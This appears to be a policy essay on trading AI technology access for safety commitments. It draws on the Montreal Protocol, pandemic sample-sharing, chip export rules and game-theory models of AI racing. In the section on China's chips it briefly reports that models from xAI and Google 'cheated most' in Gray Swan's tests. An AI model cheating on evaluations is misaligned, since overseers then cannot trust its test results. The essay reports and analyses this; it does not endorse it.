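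In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays developing countries' incremental costs, meaning the extra costs of following the rules. Suppose a factory must spend $3 million to stop using CFCs but would have spent $1 million of that anyway to replace old machines. The fund would pay the other $2 million.

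Countries had other reasons to join besides money. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits. These effects are hard to separate, but China and India had both demanded help with the costs, and both joined within about two years of the promise to pay.

Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and legal production of CFCs has almost ended. But joining did not guarantee compliance here either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were apparently still using it to make insulating foam. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply. Other countries could detect the violation because CFC-11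 drifts across borders and instruments can measure it.

Paying for a substitute for a harmful technology is different from sharing a dual-use one. A refrigerator factory can't damage the ozone layer with the machines it gets to replace CFCs, and each conversion reduces demand for the banned chemicals. But a government that receives a general-purpose AI model can use it for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

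The closest equivalent in AI would be to pay for the work of following safety rules. Donors could pay for inspectors to trace advanced chips, equipment to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and staff to test models before a ministry uses them. Such payments could win a government's cooperation and make the world safer even if the government never received a more capable model. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would instead pay mostly for compute, data and skills, and Guterres's plan does not appear to require recipients to follow a common safety rule.

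### Virus samples in return for vaccines

With influenza, poor countries had virus samples that rich ones needed. For decades, governments had sent flu samples to laboratories in a World Health Organization (WHO) network, which used them to track the virus and help companies make vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had recorded more human deaths from the disease than any other country, and had learnt that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. The government objected that it was giving away samples used to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

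The refusal made it harder for foreign scientists to see whether the virus was becoming more dangerous. After four years of negotiations, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and vaccine makers that want the samples must sign contracts with WHO. A company can, for example, promise to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, or to reserve that share for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, most of which helps countries prepare.

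The contracts bind companies more firmly than a general promise between governments would. But no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies will deliver. A government whose own people are dying may block a factory's vaccine exports, as India largely did during its severe Covid wave in 2021.

Countries are now trying to extend the exchange to other diseases. On 20 May 2025, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to be legally binding, but left the hardest part, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. According to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*, the annex will govern how countries share dangerous pathogens and the medical products that manufacturers develop as a result. Under the agreement, participating companies would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments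 and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

Negotiators working on the pandemic treaty's PABS annex missed their May 2026 deadline and got another year. Moon, in *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*, describes "frustration and gloom" among the delegates. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom its advisory group should report to. The draft left open whether to exclude flu viruses, which already have their own framework, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. After two weeks of talks in November, countries said they still intended to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic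 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Countries can't ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, so a dispute over benefits has delayed all of the agreement's other rules. But a treaty without benefits might not have moved faster, because countries that expect to supply samples could have rejected it altogether.

Most poor countries have less bargaining power over AI than Indonesia had over bird flu, because no company needs Malawi's permission to train a model. The exceptions include India, which has a huge market, and countries that smugglers move chips through, which can demand something in return for stopping the smuggling. Information about a failure, such as a new way to hijack AI agents, may be the closest equivalent to Indonesia's virus samples.

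### AI agreements with little exchange in them

So far, governments have mostly kept offers of AI technology separate from promises about AI safety.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117–2 to appoint the members of its Scientific Panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. This is good evidence that many governments want a shared source of advice about AI, but weak evidence that they would accept limits. The Panel can't order anyone to do anything, so voting for it committed governments to almost nothing, and 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote. The United States, which voted against, has most of the world's AI computing power. The countries in favour also weren't voting in return for technology, so the vote doesn't show whether sharing it wins support.

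China's World AI Cooperation Organization has more to offer its members. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, and Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, or about 15% of UN members, signed its founding agreement. Its declared purposes include narrowing the gap in access to AI and coordinating rules and technical standards.

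These offers may explain why some countries joined, but China does not seem to have made any of them conditional on a safety commitment. The free models are also a poor reason to join, since non-members can download them too. If members came to depend on Chinese training, chips and cloud services, China could perhaps use that influence to persuade them to adopt safety rules, but it could just as easily use it to sell more Chinese equipment.

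The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, by contrast, contains safety promises but no commitment to share technology. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web. They promised to allow outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

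Such vague promises make it easy to join the Paris Call and hard to show that anyone has broken it. A company could decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for its newest model and still claim to comply. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Call's principles would give outsiders a reason to join, but governments would first have to turn those principles into duties an inspector could check.

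### What suppliers have demanded so far

Some AI suppliers already attach conditions, mostly to commercial deals. When Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

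The Biden administration had planned a more general bargain. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have let most countries buy up to about 50,000 advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. A government could have doubled its limit by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, so we don't know how many governments would have signed.

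All these conditions were mainly meant to keep advanced technology away from China. They may also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a data centre that is hard for Chinese spies to enter is also hard for terrorists. But the announced terms did not require the buyers to test models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or join a halt to AI development.

The aid programmes described earlier require even less, and none appears to make a recipient government accept a common safety standard. Project Glasswing had security requirements, but they applied to individual organisations, not to their governments. There is therefore no good example yet of AI aid winning a government's support for safety rules, and no example of a serious attempt that failed.

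### Which precedents fit AI

A bargain's success depends partly on whether the benefit itself is dangerous, whether outsiders can detect cheating, and whether the supplier can withdraw the benefit.

| What the recipient gets | Does it add to the danger? | Can outsiders detect cheating? | Can the supplier stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, through skills and plutonium | Often, through inspections and spying | Partly, by withholding fuel |
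| Substitutes for CFCs | Hardly at all | Yes, by measuring the air | Partly, by withholding later payments |
| Pandemic vaccines | No | Yes, if a country openly refuses to share samples, but it may hide an outbreak | Yes, until delivery |
| Hosted AI model | Somewhat | Partly, because the provider can monitor use | Yes |
| Open-weight AI model | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Rarely | No |
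| Large shipment of AI chips | Yes | Partly, through inspections and chip tracking | Partly, by refusing further sales |

A hosted model resembles imported reactor fuel in that a country can come to depend on it and the supplier can withhold it. The resemblance is weaker if the country can download a free replacement within months, because Taiwan could not replace imported uranium so easily. Reactor suppliers were also fairly united. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used fuel supplies to control its clients' nuclear programmes much as the United States did, even though the two were rivals. Of the twelve countries that Miller counts as makers of fuel for the most common type of reactor, eleven belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American and Chinese AI companies have no similar arrangement, so a government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can turn to the other.

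Nuclear inspections are a reasonable guide to monitoring frontier training, which needs large buildings full of rare chips and a lot of electricity. They offer little guidance on monitoring someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few processors, because that work releases nothing into the air that a foreign laboratory could measure.

Trading AI aid for restraint is difficult. Frontier training is the easiest activity to monitor, but aid recipients don't do any, so they give up almost nothing by promising to abstain. Some of their citizens could misuse an open-weight model, but outsiders would struggle to notice, and the supplier could not take the model back.

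Sharing technology in exchange for support will probably work best for rules that every government has to enforce at home, such as tracing chips and screening DNA orders. Governments can check much of this work by auditing records and placing test orders. A donor could pay for it, as the Multilateral Fund paid to replace CFCs, in instalments that stop if the government stops enforcing the rules. Access to a good hosted model could be an extra reward.

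Such a bargain would do little to restrain the countries with the most advanced AI. Article VI of the nuclear treaty requires the recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals greatly since the 1980s, mainly through agreements with each other, but the world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads more than half a century after the treaty took effect. If China and the United States ever agree to limit frontier AI, it will probably be because each wants the other to stop, and giving African ministries better access to AI won't make either country want that.

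## Whether wider access slows or speeds up racing

Developers race when each fears that a rival will finish first, and they may skip safety work to save time. Critics of wider access expect it to add competitors, while supporters expect exclusion to make rivals more hostile and push excluded countries into racing. A simple 2013 model includes both effects and gives a rough idea of how large one must be to outweigh the other.

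### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

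A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all of them settle on the same safety level:

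*s = μ / (e × n)*

*chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)*

When μ is at least *e × n*, every team is completely safe. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* is 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.5 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.005. But a disaster is now 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level. If both had started at a safety level of 0.8, the same cut would have gained 0.008 and lost 0.005, and they would have kept cutting safety until both reached 0.5.

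The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, with μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% | 90% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns only its own capability, and it is also 67% if every team knows all teams' capabilities. In the second case, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up. A leader that is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up could draw level only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. Teams in third place or below have no effect.

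More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

### How much goodwill an extra team costs

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing the number of teams (*n*) by encouraging mergers, and reducing enmity between teams (*e*) by building trust between nations, starting joint projects, and sharing technologies or discoveries. The first recommendation gives some support to critics of diffusion, who worry about *n*, and the second to supporters, who worry about *e*.

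In the version without information, risk depends on enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) only through their product. A policy that turns two teams into three therefore lowers the risk only if it also cuts enmity by more than a third. Going from five teams to six requires a cut of more than a sixth. Excluding a third team lowers the risk only if it raises enmity between the first two by less than half.

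The result is similar when all competitors know each other's capabilities. If the leader shares technology that halves its lead from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, unless enmity also halves.

Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so the model can't settle the dispute. It also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, although the United States fears a Chinese victory more than a British one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Still, the model implies that a transfer affects the race only if it creates a team that could win, strengthens one that might, or changes how much the existing teams fear each other's victory, so sharing a diagnostic app for nurses would not affect it.

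### What later models change

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful version of a technology, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait until it understands the technology better.

A state that is behind in an AI race waits if it is far behind or not very hostile, but cuts corners on safety if it is hostile and close enough to have a chance. In the second case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race, in which a hopeless runner gives up while one who is slightly behind is tempted to cheat. Helping the state that is behind can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, whereas greater hostility never makes it safer.

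They also find that a safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with mild enmity, the laggard holds back if its most powerful version has an 18% chance of causing a disaster but deploys it if the chance is 16%. This small improvement brings a second reckless player into the race. Larger improvements eventually lower the overall risk.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could share technology to stop a laggard from racing. The laggard gives up the most powerful form of AI. In return, each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

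Sharing knowledge with a laggard can persuade it to stop racing in cases where offering money would often fail. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise.

When the prize is large and ordinary AI advances are valuable, though, the bargain can work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, only a gap of two discoveries suits both sides. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three discoveries ahead would rather stop sharing.

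Two papers by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine when rivals slow down without outside enforcement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. They race if the danger of outrunning safety research is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself. Faster safety research favours pacing. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices.

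The other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds distrust between companies. Each company thinks its rival might never stop racing, and if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner of a race gains a sizeable advantage, even the risk of an enormous shared catastrophe need not deter the competitors.

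Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both of their models may also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments' trust in each other and ability to see what the other is doing matter more than how many other countries have AI.

### China and the chips it could not buy

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race. Barnett and Scher list an arms race among the drawbacks of an American government project to dominate AI. The best available test is China, which the United States has been cutting off from advanced chips since 2019, beginning with the electronics company Huawei.

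Chinese chipmakers responded to US export controls by rushing to become self-sufficient, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025, roughly the same as Huawei's, and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia's would fall to 8% and Huawei's would rise to 50%. By some measures, Huawei's best commercial AI chips are now comparable to Nvidia's H200. In *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry*, Cao (2026) describes Chinese technology giants switching from general-purpose chips, which American companies dominate, to custom chips.

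Huang wants to sell chips to China, so he has an interest in blaming the controls. China's ambitions are also older than the controls. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2017 it announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls probably changed Chinese companies' behavior more than the government's goals. Companies that had preferred Nvidia now had a reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei gained customers whose purchases could fund its next design.

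President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, but by then Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. In July 2026 Beijing was reportedly ready to allow some purchases. The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) cites analysts who saw this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips while China still aimed for self-sufficiency. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, calls the plan tentative and says it covers a small number of chips for a handful of the largest companies.

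Lifting the ban did not restore China's earlier dependence on Nvidia. This may be because denying access created lasting distrust, because China always meant to replace Nvidia and became able to, or both.

The controls have also slowed China down. Demand for AI chips there still exceeds supply, as ABC News reports, and smugglers find plenty of buyers. The controls therefore seem to have made China more determined to catch up but less able to do so, and their net effect on the race is uncertain. It is even less clear whether they made Chinese developers less careful. Z.ai's models have weak safeguards, and pressure to catch up may be one reason. But the two models that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests came from xAI and Google, which have no trouble buying chips.

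### The Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

In January 2025, the Biden administration planned to limit chip sales under its AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered the weights of some advanced models. The limits applied to a middle group of countries that included India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, even though Poland is in NATO.

Industry and allied governments protested the rule, and the Trump administration dropped it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the administration formally removed most of it only on 19 November 2026. The protests show that governments disliked being in the middle group, but not that any of them would have started racing.

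The rule that replaced it is narrower and mainly targets China. It deals first with remote access, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country instead of importing them. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. If the regional pool's 2,750 processors were H100s, renting a little over a quarter of them to Chinese companies would exceed that threshold. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

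The other main change is that advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, because the United States fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt, so an American cloud provider can equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. This may do little to make Malaysia feel independent.

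So far the reactions have been diplomatic. Singapore defended its reputation as a trusted business hub and asked American officials for details, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the United States never explained why it included Brazil. It suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has planned a large data centre. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, which is far too short for anyone to build an alternative to Nvidia.

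### Three older refusals

Governments denied a technology in the past have responded in different ways. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues that Britain needed its own bomb so that no later foreign secretary would be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him. A small group of ministers approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States agreed to share nuclear secrets again.

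Resentment clearly played a part, but British military chiefs, thinking of the Soviet Union, had asked for a bomb in 1945, before the Act existed. The refusal made the British bomb more independent and more expensive. It probably also made the decision to build the bomb easier, but it may not have caused that decision.

India's experience is closer to the case of AI chips. In the 1980s it wanted a powerful American supercomputer for scientific research. The United States feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it would sell India only a weaker machine for weather forecasting, under strict conditions. In 1988 India set up a government centre to build its own, and the first one, PARAM 8000, was ready in 1991. The engineers built it by linking many ordinary processors that they could buy abroad. The machine was useful, and India kept building supercomputers,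 but the country did not become a leader in the field.

In the 1980s Argentina was developing a ballistic missile, Condor II, with Egyptian and Iraqi partners and European parts. In 1987 seven rich countries agreed to restrict exports of missile technology. Parts and money became scarce, and a new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with the United States. Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s and in 1993 joined the group of countries that had restricted its supplies. Joining made it easier for Argentina to import technology for civilian use.

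Three cases are weak evidence, especially because historians remember dramatic refusals better than dull ones. But they suggest that denial fails when a government believes its security depends on the technology and can manage with the resources it already has. Argentina, by contrast, had no pressing need for a long-range missile and was offered something it wanted more.

### Countries that cannot race

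Most aid recipients cannot afford frontier training, so they don't increase the number of competitors in the race. Their resentment at being left out may be justified and may lose the leading countries votes at the UN, but it doesn't make them competitors.

Countries that get their AI from abroad can still affect the race as customers. If the United States and China each fear losing a country to the other, they may attach fewer safety conditions to what they offer. Suppose an American supplier insists that a ministry test its AI agents before they handle payments, and a Chinese supplier doesn't. The American supplier might drop the requirement to win the contract. This race also sacrifices safety for speed, but the likely damage is to one country's payment system, and the two governments could prevent it by agreeing on the same minimum conditions.

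### Middle powers

A second group of countries might train large models or host a lot of compute. It includes South Korea, India, France, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Many of them have "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to put models, chips or data under national control.

Governments investing in AI give different reasons for doing so. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. It wants to be one of the top three AI powers and to depend less on foreign companies. In 2024 India approved about $1.25 billion over five years, citing self-reliance and the needs of its own economy and languages. The Gulf states want industries that will outlast oil. France talks of European independence, but up to €50 billion of the €109 billion in AI investment that Macron announced in February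 2025 was to come from the United Arab Emirates.

Commerce and fear of being cut off seem to drive these programmes more than resentment or a wish to win the race outright. The temporary American ban on Mythos in June 2026 shows that this fear has some basis.

Sharing is more likely to change this group's behaviour than any other group's. If South Korea could rely on a foreign model that handled Korean well and that nobody could switch off for political reasons, it would have less reason to pay for its own. Free open-weight models already provide some of this security, though they bring the misuse problems described earlier. A guaranteed hosted service would keep the provider's safeguards in place, but it would need a supplier whose government kept its promises.

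The bargain Stafford and Trager describe would also require something in return, such as a promise not to train models above an agreed size. It works only while the middle power could plausibly resume racing. South Korea would therefore need to keep some chips and skilled people, and the United States would have to accept this. None of the current commercial deals includes such an exchange.

What a leader shares also determines which term in the model changes. If Abu Dhabi hosts a cluster that OpenAI uses, an existing American team becomes stronger and *n* stays the same. If a Chinese company rents the cluster, the runner-up gets closer to the leader. If G42 uses it to train its own frontier model, there is a new team. The chips are the same in all three cases, so an export licence that specifies who may use them can do more to slow racing than one that only limits their number.

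### The leaders

The United States and China race mainly because each fears for its security if the other wins. Companies within each country also race for profit, though some of their leaders say they would rather slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September he called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed this. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to do this.

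Foreign aid has little bearing on racing. What the leaders share with each other, such as safety research, might matter more. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but Stafford and colleagues' finding about small improvements suggests that this benefit isn't guaranteed.

Theories conflict on whether sharing information about unreleased AI models would slow racing. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes it harder for companies to pace development. The findings differ largely because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's can see a rival slow down and respond. Real developers make new decisions every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is probably the better guide, provided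 that inspectors or the companies themselves can reveal a slowdown quickly.

Selling China more chips might ease some resentment, but Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that China would keep building its own chip industry anyway. Unless China accepted a limit on frontier training in exchange, the sales would mostly narrow the American lead. In the 2013 model, a narrower lead reduces safety if enmity stays the same.
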